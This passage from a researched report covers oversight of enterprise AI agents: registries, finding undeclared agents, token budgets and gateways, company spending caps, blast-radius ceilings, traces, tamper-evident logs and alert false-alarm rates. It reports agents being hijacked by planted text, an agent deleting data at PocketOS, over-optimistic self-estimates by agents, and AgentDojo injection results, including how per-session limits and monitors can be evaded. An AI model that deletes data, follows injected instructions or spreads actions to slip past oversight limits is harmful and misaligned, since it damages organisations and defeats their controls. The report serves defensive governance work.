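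### The cloud providers' registries

AWS, Microsoft and Google all brought their registries to general availability between May and August 2026.

| | AWS Agent Registry | Microsoft Agent 365 | Google Cloud Agent Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement or preview | 9 April 2026 | 18 November 2025 | 22 April 2026 |
| General availability | 31 August 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| Agents it can list without manual entry | Those on AWS's own agent platform and gateways | Those from Microsoft's building tools and from some partners; in preview, those on AWS and Google Cloud | Google's built-in agents and those on its main agent platform; others on Google Cloud if developers label them |
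| Main use beyond the list | Finding and reusing agents | Security and management controls, including the blocking of some local agents | Deciding which destinations the gateway allows |

AWS (2026) offers its registry in five regions, and a company can share one registry across all its AWS accounts. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Agent Registry in Preview to Govern AI Agent Sprawl* (2026) reported in April that the registry can also hold records of agents on other clouds or on the company's own servers. Someone has to create those records or give AWS a web address where it can fetch the agent's description.

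Companies that adopted AWS's preview had to move their records to a new version with a different format. The migration guide set 17 September 2026 as the closing date for the old version and any records still in it. It also gave 6 August as the release date, which AWS missed by 25 days, so the closing date may have moved too.

Microsoft also moved its agent registry, from its identity system, Entra, to Agent 365. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) presented the Entra registry as the "single source of truth", but the company removed the registry pages from Entra on 1 May 2026. According to *Agent registry convergence*, Entra now shows only agents with an Entra identity, while Agent 365 also lists agents without one. The page also warns that some older blueprints, the templates for agent identities, may not appear in the new registry until someone registers them. Microsoft's documentation is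 inconsistent about the programming interface that companies had used to register agents. The convergence page describes it as still supported, but *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, a notice to administrators, says that Microsoft will retire it and that companies will have to re-register the agents they registered through it.

Any administrator with the right role can view Microsoft's list of agents without a special licence. The controls cost extra, and Agent 365 bought on its own costs $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents.

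At first, Google automatically registered agents only in the cloud project where a company had switched on the registry. Many companies give each team its own project, so a central registry would have missed most teams' agents unless someone entered them by hand. According to its release notes, Google released a preview feature that combines several projects on 30 October 2026.

A company that builds agents on Microsoft's cloud, AWS and Google Cloud may end up with three central registries. Microsoft's import of agents from the other two clouds is meant to solve this. The version Microsoft (2026) announced in May was a preview that could list those agents but not yet start, stop or delete them.

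### Finding agents that nobody registered

An organisation can look for undeclared agents in four places.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Programs that connect to model providers or MCP servers | Agents in a supplier's cloud, and laptops on other networks |
| Cloud accounts | Agents on the cloud providers' agent platforms | Agents that look like ordinary programs, and accounts the company doesn't know about |
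| Software on staff computers | Agent programs that the scanner recognises | New or renamed programs, and everything in the cloud |
| Billing records | Teams, accounts and keys that pay for model use | Free tools, personal subscriptions and agents included in the price of other software |

Network traffic shows that a program is using a model, but an employee's chat and an agent's work can look alike from outside. Finding agents is easier if all calls to models go through one point. Uber has a gateway for the calls its agents make to outside models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. An organisation with a similar gateway could compare the callers with its registry every day and investigate any that aren't listed.

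Automatic searches of cloud accounts still depend partly on developers. According to Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents*, a developer who runs an agent on Google's Kubernetes service has to label it as an agent. Without the label, the agent looks like any other program, so the registry misses agents whose developers didn't know the rule or didn't want to follow it.

Scanners that look for agents on staff computers have to recognise each product. At launch, Microsoft's scanner detected only OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, and only on Windows computers. It would have missed Claude Code on developers' Macs, for example. Microsoft planned to add Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent later.

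Billing records are harder to evade because most model use costs someone money. But they identify only an account or key, and several agents may share one key.

Scans can also miss sub-agents because they may run only briefly. A coding agent may start a sub-agent to search a project that finishes in 20 seconds, and an hourly snapshot has a 1 in 180 chance of catching it. If the sub-agent runs inside the parent's program with the same credentials, the network and billing records show only the parent. Registering every sub-agent would fill the registry with agents that no longer exist. It makes more sense for the parent's entry to list the kinds of sub-agent it may start and their permissions, and for the logs to identify each copy, as Chan, Wei and colleagues propose.

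Agents inside purchased software are the hardest to find. Suppose a company's helpdesk supplier adds an agent that reads customers' complaints and issues refunds. The agent runs on the supplier's servers and uses the supplier's account with a model provider, and the subscription price stays the same. All four methods could miss it. Microsoft has arranged for agents from some suppliers, including Zendesk and Egnyte, to appear in Agent 365 with no extra work by the customer. With other suppliers, the company has to ask about agents before it buys and require in the contract that the supplier announce any new ones.

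Two imperfect searches can still give a rough idea of how many agents both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose a scan of staff laptops finds 60 agents, a search of network traffic from the same laptops finds 50, and 30 agents appear in both results. The company has found 80 different agents. The network search caught 30 of the scanner's 60, or half, so if it catches half of all agents, the total is

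50 ÷ (30 ÷ 60) = 100,

and about 20 remain undiscovered. The calculation assumes that being found by one method doesn't make an agent more likely to be found by the other. In practice, popular products are easier to spot both ways, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate also leaves out the helpdesk supplier's refund agent, which doesn't run on a laptop at all.

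## How do token budgets work, and what do they control?

A scan may miss an unregistered agent, but somebody still has to pay for the model it uses. If the organisation pays, it can limit the spending without knowing what the agent does. But to choose a sensible limit, it needs a rough estimate of what a task should cost, which is hard to predict for agents.

### Why an agent's cost is hard to predict

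Providers charge for input tokens, the text sent to the model, and for output tokens, the text it produces. The harness resends the whole accumulated prompt on every turn of the loop. If the agent reads a long file on turn 3, the organisation pays for that file on every later turn. *TokenCast* (2026), which tries to forecast agents' token use, notes that the remaining cost of a task therefore depends on how many calls are still to come and how long each will be.

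Suppose an agent starts with *c* tokens of context, each turn adds *g* tokens, and the task takes *n* turns. The first turn sends *c* tokens, the second *c* + *g*, and the last *c* + *g*(*n* − 1). Total input is

*nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2.

With *c* = 20,000 and *g* = 3,000, a 50-turn task uses 4.675 million input tokens and a 100-turn task uses 16.85 million, 3.6 times as many.

Caching reduces the cost considerably. The provider keeps a processed copy of text it has recently received and charges less when the same text arrives again. According to *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026), reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price. Writing to it costs 1.25 times the normal price if the copy lasts five minutes, and twice the normal price if it lasts an hour. In the example, each turn would read the old context from the cache and write only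 the new 3,000 tokens.

The table applies these multiples to a price of $2.50 per million input tokens, which *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives for gpt-4o, an older OpenAI model. For a model that costs twice as much, every dollar figure doubles.

| | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 4.675 million | 16.85 million |
| Cost without caching | $11.69 | $42.13 |
| Cost with a five-minute cache | $1.65 | $5.12 |
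| Cost with a one-hour cache | $1.96 | $5.72 |

The saving also depends on how long people pause between turns. If a developer takes a ten-minute break before turn 50, the five-minute cache expires, and the next turn has to write all 167,000 tokens to the cache again. That adds about $0.47, which is more than the $0.31 the one-hour cache would have added to the whole run. Uber switched its interactive sessions to the one-hour cache because its engineers often left them idle, but it kept the five-minute cache for sub-agents, which finish quickly.

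Output tokens add to this cost. In an experiment with the model Kimi K3, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because nearly all the input came from the cache. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), by contrast, concluded that input tokens drive the cost. Both can be right, because whether input or output costs more in total depends on the model's prices and on how much of the input is cached. A token budget is therefore a poor substitute for a budget in money. At the prices above, a million cached input tokens cost $0.25, while a million output tokens from gpt-4o cost $10.

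Cutting tokens can raise costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tools' output increased the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to look for the missing information.

The number of turns is also uncertain, because the agent chooses its own steps. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the most expensive runs of a task generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* measured a typical spread of ×1.34, so if a task usually costs $10, roughly two thirds of runs would cost between $7.50 and $13.40. The spread grew in proportion to the cost, and rewording the task description didn't reduce it. Very long tasks are even harder to budget for. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that early runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of such tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens, and a few used far more.

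Agents' own estimates of how much budget they will need are unreliable. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier agents predict, at each step, how much more of their budget they would need. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept working on tasks they were unlikely to finish. More capable agents were only slightly better at judging their budgets. Separate forecasting software may do better. In replays of recorded runs, using *TokenCast*'s forecasts to control budgets saved 21.3% of the tokens without changing the share of runs that finished.

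### Where a limit can sit

An organisation can set a budget for a person, a team, an agent or a task. According to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*, the advertising agency PMG limits each employee to $50 a day, while another agency, Dept, caps teams instead of individuals. Uber has separate spending tiers for agents that run without an engineer starting them.

| Level | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
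|---|---|---|---|
| Person | PMG's $50 a day | One employee's unusually heavy use | Agents that run under nobody's account |
| Team | Dept's team caps | A project that costs more than planned | Which member or agent is responsible |
| Agent | Uber's tiers for unattended agents | A scheduled agent that gets stuck | Whether each task was worth its cost |
| Task | $5 for one bug fix | A single run that loops | Thousands of runs that each cost $4 |

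The budget period also matters. With a monthly limit of $1,500, an agent that gets stuck on a Friday evening could spend the whole amount by Monday. A daily limit of $50 would keep the loss to about $150, but it would also interrupt a developer who needs $80 in one day for a large task. At PMG, staff who reach their limit more than once get a bigger budget or advice on choosing models.

A soft limit only leads to a warning or a conversation. At the agency Brainlabs, for example, employees who use up their allowance show their work to the head of department. A hard limit makes the system refuse further calls. A warning suits a person watching the session, but does little to stop an agent running at night, because nobody may read it until morning.

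Some limits only change who pays. Since October 2026, Accenture has funded $29 of Claude use per employee each month from its central budget. Despite its headline, TechRadar's *Accenture employees will only be able to spend $29 on Claude* reports that staff can spend more if a project or team pays. Business Today's *AI is changing how you work* reports the company's clarification that the $29 isn't a hard limit. A project manager who sees the charge can judge whether the work was worth it, which the finance department usually can't.

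Limits on single tasks are the hardest to set. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* summarises research in which accuracy peaked at a moderate cost and failed attempts cost more than successful ones, partly because agents repeated the same file views and retries. This suggests that a limit somewhat above the usual cost would mostly stop runs that were going to fail. But a company that already has a cap cannot check this from its records. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) points out that a low-cost failure looks the same whether the agent was stuck or the cap stopped it just before it succeeded. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to run some tasks with the cap and similar ones without it.

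The same work proposes telling the agent its limit, on the hypothesis that an informed agent will waste less and complete at least as many tasks. A more drastic option is to take away the agent's choice of steps. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* cites an earlier system that replaced free tool use with a fixed sequence of steps. This cut the cost of resolving a software issue from about $2.50 to $0.70, and the system resolved more issues. However, a fixed sequence is less flexible and suits only similar tasks.

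### How a gateway enforces a limit

To enforce a budget, an organisation must be able to refuse calls to the model. It usually does this at a gateway that all such calls must pass through, much like the gateways that check permissions. The gateway identifies the caller, finds the matching budget and forwards the call if any money remains. Otherwise, it refuses the call. The provider's reply includes the number of tokens used, which the gateway converts into a cost and deducts from the budget.

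The cost of a call is deducted after the provider has done the work, so an agent with $0.01 left can make a call that costs $0.50. For one agent this is a minor overrun, but several agents working in parallel can each overspend in this way.

Khan reproduced this with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units, each unit a small fraction of a cent. Each agent made one call that cost 23 units. All three checked the balance before any had paid, so all three went ahead and spent 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 trials.

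The remedy is for the program to estimate the highest likely cost of a call, here 31 units, and reserve that amount beforehand. A lock ensures that only one agent at a time can check the budget and reserve money. After the call, the program returns whatever the agent didn't use.

| Event | Check the balance, pay later | Reserve first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A asks | Sees 60 left and proceeds | Reserves 31, leaving 29, and proceeds |
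| Agent B asks | Sees 60 left and proceeds | Needs 31, finds 29, and has to stop |
| Agent C asks | Sees 60 left and proceeds | Needs 31, finds 29, and has to stop |
| The calls finish | 69 spent, 9 over the limit | 23 spent, 8 returned, 37 left |

Reserving budget always kept spending within the limit in Khan's trials, but it blocked a second call that the budget could have covered. The estimate has to be high because nobody knows in advance how long the model's answer will be. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Counting the input tokens exactly reduced the reservation to about 1.0 to 1.1 times the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. With reasoning models, even a cautious estimate can be too low, because providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on the answer's length doesn't cover.

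An orchestrating agent can also divide its budget among its sub-agents in advance. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents that work together, a sub-agent's share comes out of its parent's allowance, so they can't both spend it. The method depends on correct bookkeeping. An early version of the library accepted negative amounts, so a parent that gave a sub-agent minus $10 would have gained $10. Fixed shares can also be too small to use. When Khan divided 60 units among three agents, each got 20, but a single call needed 31, so none could start. With 100 units, all three finished.

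Common products don't always reserve funds. Khan compared several on a task that caused repeated retries. Three agent frameworks that limit the number of steps exceeded the spending limit in every run, as did LiteLLM, a gateway that deducts the cost after each call. Limiting steps doesn't cap the cost, because later turns send more text and a single tool result can be very large. At Uber, an agent's request for 50 rows from a wide database table used 1.4 million tokens. Khan acknowledges that his settings made repeated runs nearly identical, so 30 failures for one product amount to about one observation. He was also testing his own budget library, although he reports that a four-line counter worked just as well for a single agent.

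Such overruns have happened outside the laboratory. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from the public issue pages of 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. In the largest, one user lost about $2,150. Retry loops were the most common cause in his wider collection of 110 reports, and 11 of those involved parallel agents. Khan searched for budget problems in projects likely to have them, so the collection doesn't measure how often agents overspend. Companies also rarely describe their own overruns in public.

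### Uber's spending limits

Uber's overrun happened because its staff took to coding agents faster than the company had planned, not because of a faulty loop. In April 2026, its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending*, describes this more narrowly as the Claude Code budget.

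By June, Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed to Lung in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*. The limit applied separately to agentic coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, so an engineer who used both could spend $3,000 a month. Employees could track their spending on a dashboard and ask for permission to exceed the cap.

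The company's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, doubted that the spending had produced more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said in an interview that Mint quoted. A cap doesn't settle this question, because the same limit applies to an engineer who repairs the payment system and one who generates code that nobody uses.

In August, Medisetty, an engineer at Uber, said that engineers there now have one spending tier across all their interactive tools instead of a budget for each. They see a running total in the terminal and receive alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending. A manager has to approve a move to a higher tier. Medisetty presents this as a way to avoid strict caps. News reports in November still gave the $1,500 limit, and he doesn't say how the tiers relate to it.

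He also reports that weekly requests to agents grew 9.4 times between February and August, while total AI spending had roughly levelled off since April. With the model held constant, 1,000 requests cost almost 34% less than at their peak, and a session cost 52% less than at its June peak. The headline *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) claims more than these figures support, because unit costs fell but Uber's total spending was still higher in August than in February. Measuring from a peak also makes the improvement look larger.

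The spending limits probably account for only part of this, because Uber also made several technical changes in the same months. The cost formula shows why they would help. Descriptions of more than 100 installed tools used to add 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to the starting context. At 60,000 tokens, that is 3 million extra input tokens over 50 turns. Uber's agents now look up tools only when they need them. Uber also summarises a session's history once it reaches 400,000 tokens, gives sub-agents cheaper models by default and lets one script do work that used to take several turns. Medisetty doesn't separate the effects of these changes from those of the limits.

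### What usage rankings reward

Only months before the caps, several companies had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible. Stanciuc defines "tokenmaxxing" as spending ever more on AI, assuming that more use means more value.

An employee at Meta built a ranking of token use called "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 colleagues and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". These employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. The highest individual total was 281 billion, about as much input as 60,000 of the 50-turn runs in the earlier example. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Meta soon closed the ranking because data had leaked outside the company, not because of waste, according to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track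 employees, then shuts it down*.

Amazon's staff had a similar ranking, KiroRank. The company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and some employees had agents do unnecessary work to move up the ranking, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on a Financial Times report. Officially, token counts played no part in performance reviews, but one employee said that managers looked at them anyway, which created "perverse incentives".

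Ranking employees by token use rewards them for choosing wasteful methods. In the example, an employee whose agent fixes a fault in 50 turns scores 4.675 million tokens, one whose agent needs 100 turns for the same fault scores 16.85 million, and one who fixes it by hand scores zero.

Amazon closed KiroRank after Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*. Amazon still records token use to manage costs. ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* reports that new guidance for Amazon's engineers calls it "a finding, not a failing" when AI tools don't help with a task.

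Other companies have set limits, though few details are public. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Walmart among the companies that cap staff use and cites reports that AT&T restricts some employees' access to GitHub Copilot. Meta has since introduced token budgets, according to Mint's *AI for everyone, but at what cost?*. Apple reportedly cut the daily allowance of some engineering teams from $300 to $200 and is considering $100. The reports rely on unnamed sources. Some employees said that few colleagues had ever used the full $300, and a limit that few people reach affects a company's financial planning more than its employees' behaviour.

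Caps can distort behaviour too. An engineer near the end of her allowance may choose a weaker model that makes more mistakes, or move the work to a personal account, where the company can't see it. Measuring results avoids some of these problems. For its unattended agents, Uber tracks the cost of each merged code change or completed review, along with signs of quality such as how often engineers undo a change.

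### How closely companies track the cost

Many companies think they manage these costs better than the evidence suggests. The research firm IDC asked enterprises worldwide about agents in its July 2026 Future Enterprise Resiliency and Spending Survey. *The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (IDC, 2026) reports that 61.8% rated their own cost governance as "defined" or "optimizing", but only 45.4% had real-time dashboards that tracked token use and cost for each workflow.

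If both figures cover the same companies, at least 16% of them claimed fairly mature governance without such a dashboard. The two answers don't necessarily conflict, because a "defined" process can rely on monthly invoices. That may be enough for a few agents with small bills, but not for an agent that can spend a month's budget over a weekend.

IDC also found that 67% of enterprises had exceeded their budget for agents by more than 10% in the previous 12 months. Most of these were between 10% and 25% over, and 5.4% of all enterprises were more than 50% over. IDC calls this a visibility problem, but its summary doesn't show that companies with dashboards overspent less. A company could watch its spending in real time and still go over budget because its staff found the agents useful, as Uber's did. IDC doesn't give the number of respondents, and it sells advice on managing these costs.

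*Beyond Code Generation* cites a survey by the FinOps Foundation, an association for people who manage technology spending, in which 98% of respondents said they now manage spending on AI. This shows that the work has become routine for specialists, but not how many companies employ such specialists or how well they do the work.

### Budgets as a limit on harm

A token budget limits how long an agent can keep going. It stops a retry loop even if nobody has noticed the loop or knows its cause. It also limits harm that takes many steps. If an attacker plants text that gets an agent to write to every customer in turn, a $5 budget may run out after a few hundred messages. Unlike a permission rule, the budget works even if the messages aren't identified as harmful.

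But the cost of an action has little to do with the damage it does. Suppose the agent in the earlier example deletes a production database on turn 10. With caching, the input for that turn costs about two cents, so any budget large enough for useful work would also cover the deletion. In a real case, an agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS. A budget would just as easily cover sending a single email that contains a password. A token budget also counts only the use of the model. If an agent spends a few cents on a command that rents a hundred servers, the budget doesn't include the bill for the servers.

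A hard stop can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving customers to a new billing system by closing each old account and then opening a new one. If the budget runs out between those two steps, one customer has no account, and the agent can't fix this because it would need another call to the model. The organisation could instead refuse to start a new customer when the budget is low, or reserve enough to finish the current one. It would be better still to have ordinary software carry out both steps together or neither, so that running out of budget couldn't leave a customer without an account.

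Agents doing useful work also stop when their budget runs out. An on-call agent that has used up its monthly budget by the 25th won't investigate an outage on the 26th. If several agents share a budget, one stuck in a loop can use it up and stop the others. An attacker could cause this by planting text that keeps an agent busy. Giving critical agents separate budgets reduces this risk but leaves some money unused.

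### Budgets for actions as well as money

An organisation can also limit an agent's actions. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, a system that checks whether an agent's tool calls stay within an assigned budget. An agent allowed one deletion per task could still delete the wrong file, but it couldn't empty a folder one file at a time. If a single command can delete the whole folder, a limit on the number of deletions doesn't prevent that, so the budget also has to reflect how much each action affects.

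Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, builds several such limits into the permissions an agent receives at the start of a session. In simplified form, with invented names and values, they might look like this:

```json
{
  "max_delegation_depth": 2,
  "max_blast_radius": 0.5,
  "max_irreversible_effects": 1,
  "max_sensitivity": "internal",
  "cross_domain_combinations": 0,
  "max_compute_cost_usd": 5.00
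}
```

The agent can't change these ceilings. A gateway outside the model holds them and checks each proposed action before it runs. When the agent delegates work, the sub-agent's ceilings can't exceed its parent's.

"Blast radius" means how much damage an action could do. Someone gives every resource a score from 0 to 1 when the organisation sets up the system. Write *β*ₘₐₓ for an agent's ceiling and *β*ᵤₛₑd for the amount already used. The agent can then reach only a resource *r* within its permissions for which

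blast(*r*) ≤ *β*ₘₐₓ − *β*ᵤₛₑd.

Suppose a test database scores 0.1 and the production database 0.8. An agent with a ceiling of 0.5 can never reach the production database, however few tokens the command would use. After using the test database twice, the agent has 0.3 left. If it then starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent inherits the 0.2 already used, so the agent can't regain its full allowance by delegating. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, the set of resources within reach cannot grow from an agent to its sub-agent.

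The proof takes the scores as given, so if an administrator scores the production database at 0.1 by mistake, the gateway will let the agent use it. The gateway must also check requests one at a time, as Zhou and Zhang note, or parallel agents could exceed a blast-radius budget just as Khan's three agents exceeded theirs.

Muruaga tested the whole system on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. The success rate of attempts to send data or money out fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. It fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered things such as calendar entries. Muruaga attributes these results mainly to rules that forbid certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending an external message, and to a check of each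 action against the declared task. The six ceilings don't explain the results and were tested separately in 99 constructed delegation scenarios, all of which turned out as expected. Those tests show that the software follows its rules, but they don't show that an organisation can choose scores and ceilings that prevent real damage.

The protection also lowered the agent's task completion rate, by 13.9 percentage points under the strict settings and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same kind of action as the legitimate task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files because nobody had listed reading and then deleting as a forbidden combination.

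The system also keeps separate records for each session. As Muruaga acknowledges, an attacker can avoid the rules on combinations by spreading an attack over several sessions. A ceiling set at the start of a session presumably resets in the next one too, so an agent allowed one irreversible action per session could take ten in ten sessions. A daily limit across all of an agent's sessions would prevent this, but the gateway would need to be able to identify the agent as the same one in every session.

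## What can monitoring show, and how fast can an agent be stopped?

A token budget stops a run that uses too many tokens, but an agent can do harm without exceeding its budget or its permissions. To notice such harm, an organisation has to record its agents' actions and identify the harmful ones, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

### What a trace records

A trace is the record of one run. It consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool. Suppose an employee called Dana asks the software-request agent from the registry example for a drawing program. The trace might look like this, with invented details and the gpt-4o prices used earlier, without caching:

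| Time | Span | Content | Permission | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Run of `software-requests`, prompt version 17, for dana@example.com | "Can I have DrawFast?" | | $0.070 in total |
| 10:00:01 | Model call | 6,000 tokens in, 100 out | | $0.016 |
| 10:00:04 | `search_software_list` | DrawFast: not listed | Allowed | |
| 10:00:05 | Model call | 6,400 tokens in, 100 out | | $0.017 |
| 10:00:08 | `create_ticket` | Queue: Finance | Denied | |
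| 10:00:09 | Model call | 6,800 tokens in, 100 out | | $0.018 |
| 10:00:12 | `create_ticket` | Queue: IT; ticket 4821 | Allowed | |
| 10:00:13 | Model call | 7,200 tokens in, 100 out: "IT will review your request" | | $0.019 |

The agent first tried to write to the finance department's queue, where it has no permission, and then used the right one. One refusal like this is harmless, but a hundred in an hour could mean that a permission is set wrongly or that planted text is sending the agent to places it shouldn't go.

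Mathew and colleagues describe a dashboard that gives Uber's engineers a similar view of sessions with several agents. It lists the user, the agents and each tool call, along with the access decision.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces, so that a company can read records from different products in one place. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names fields for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the tokens used, including cached ones. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* does the same for tool calls. In this format, the refused call might become:

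```json
{
  "name": "execute_tool create_ticket",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "create_ticket",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_2",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": { "queue": "Finance" },
  "error.type": "permission_denied",
  "example.requested_by": "dana@example.com",
  "example.policy_decision": "deny"
}
```

The last two fields are the company's own additions. The conventions' tables for agent and tool spans have no field for a price, a permission decision or the person behind a request. A company can calculate the price from the token counts, but it has to get the decision from the gateway and the person's identity from the access token.

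Recording the arguments is optional, and OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, messages and model outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. With these defaults, Dana's trace would contain two attempts to create a ticket, one of which failed, but not the queue for either attempt. An investigator who suspected prompt injection couldn't read the text the agent had read. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

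The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, so an alert that searches for the old name misses newer records. One company may use both names, because OpenTelemetry tells makers of older software to keep the old format as the default.

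The project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. A company can use the conventions now, but it should test its alerts after every update.

### When a log can serve as evidence

A developer looking for a fault can work with an incomplete trace, but someone investigating a serious incident has to know whether actions are missing from the log, whether the recorded actions are attributed to the right people, and whether anyone has changed the log.

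Completeness is the hardest of these to establish. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that protects a log against tampering, but they explicitly don't promise that the log captures every action. Automatic recording can miss tools that a developer's own code runs, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add recording for those tools by hand. Many companies also save storage by keeping only a sample of their traces, which is enough to measure speed but may leave out the run an investigator needs.

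An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). One way to tell is to compare the agent's log with the records of the systems it used. If the IT queue contains ten tickets from the agent and the log only nine, the log is missing an entry. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites guidance that software should write each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of the task. Otherwise, an agent that crashes halfway might leave no record.

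A log needs more than the actor chain to show who was responsible. Under the guidance cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), it should also record who authorised the action, how sensitive the data was and the outcome of the permission check. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, since software may change the action before it runs. They also record what the approval prompt displayed if a person approved the action. They recommend that the approver sign the action cryptographically, because otherwise anyone who can write to the log can enter someone's name as the approver.

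Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In tests on synthetic data, a structured search for permission checks returned only relevant results, while only 1.3% of the results from a plain text search were relevant. The same people designed the fields and chose the test questions, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write their logs to a simple JSON file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. It recommends a log that only the software running the agent can write to, kept in storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A hash chain, like the one Prasad and colleagues propose for actor chains, would also reveal changes to old entries.

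However, an intruder who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash, so the organisation has to keep a recent hash somewhere else. Bindschaedler and colleagues group the entries into batches and publish one hash per batch on a public blockchain. Each published hash also depends on the previous one, so removing a whole batch leaves a visible gap. Entries since the last publication remain unprotected. If an intruder takes over the computer that runs the agent, the entries written afterwards may be false, and a hash chain can't detect this.

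The prototype detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the tests, as expected from the mathematics of hashing. It added a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes of 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. An organisation whose agents take a million actions a day would therefore need about half a gigabyte of storage and $23 a day. Most organisations can do without the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommend public hashes for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on whose records to trust.

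The log also has to be protected from the agent. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, NIST's cybersecurity centre calls for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. A copy in a second folder of the same cloud account doesn't help if the agent has administrator rights there. The copy should be kept in an account where the agent can add entries but not read or delete them.

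A complete log is worth stealing, because it may contain personal data that the agent retrieved and the contents of its access tokens. An organisation with a legal duty to keep logs can't avoid this risk by recording nothing. The flight recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events.

### Alerts about rare events

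Suppose an agent emails a customer list to a partner firm. A log lets an investigator find the message next week. An alert reaches a security analyst within minutes, though the message has probably gone by then. A block stops the message from leaving, but only if a program detects the problem in time.

An unnecessary log entry uses a little storage, an unnecessary alert takes up an analyst's time, and an unnecessary block interrupts useful work. It therefore makes sense to log nearly everything, send alerts about much less, and block where the harm would be serious or the rule is clear.

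Some alerts follow fixed rules, such as alerting on any deletion in production. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes others that are triggered when an agent's tool calls, arguments or resources depart from a learned baseline of its usual behaviour. Baselines work better for an agent that handles software requests all day than for a coding agent, whose work changes with every task. Switching to a new model can also change the usual pattern overnight, even when nothing is wrong.

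Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Write *p* for the share of actions that are harmful, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is true is

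*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%.

One of the ten harmful actions raises no alarm. If an analyst needs five minutes for each of the 1,009 alarms, checking them all takes 84 hours, which is a day's work for more than ten people. Analysts who find nothing in a hundred alarms in a row will probably start to skim, as people do with permission prompts.

| Change to the detector | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
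|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| It catches every harmful action | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| It wrongly flags 0.001% instead of 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
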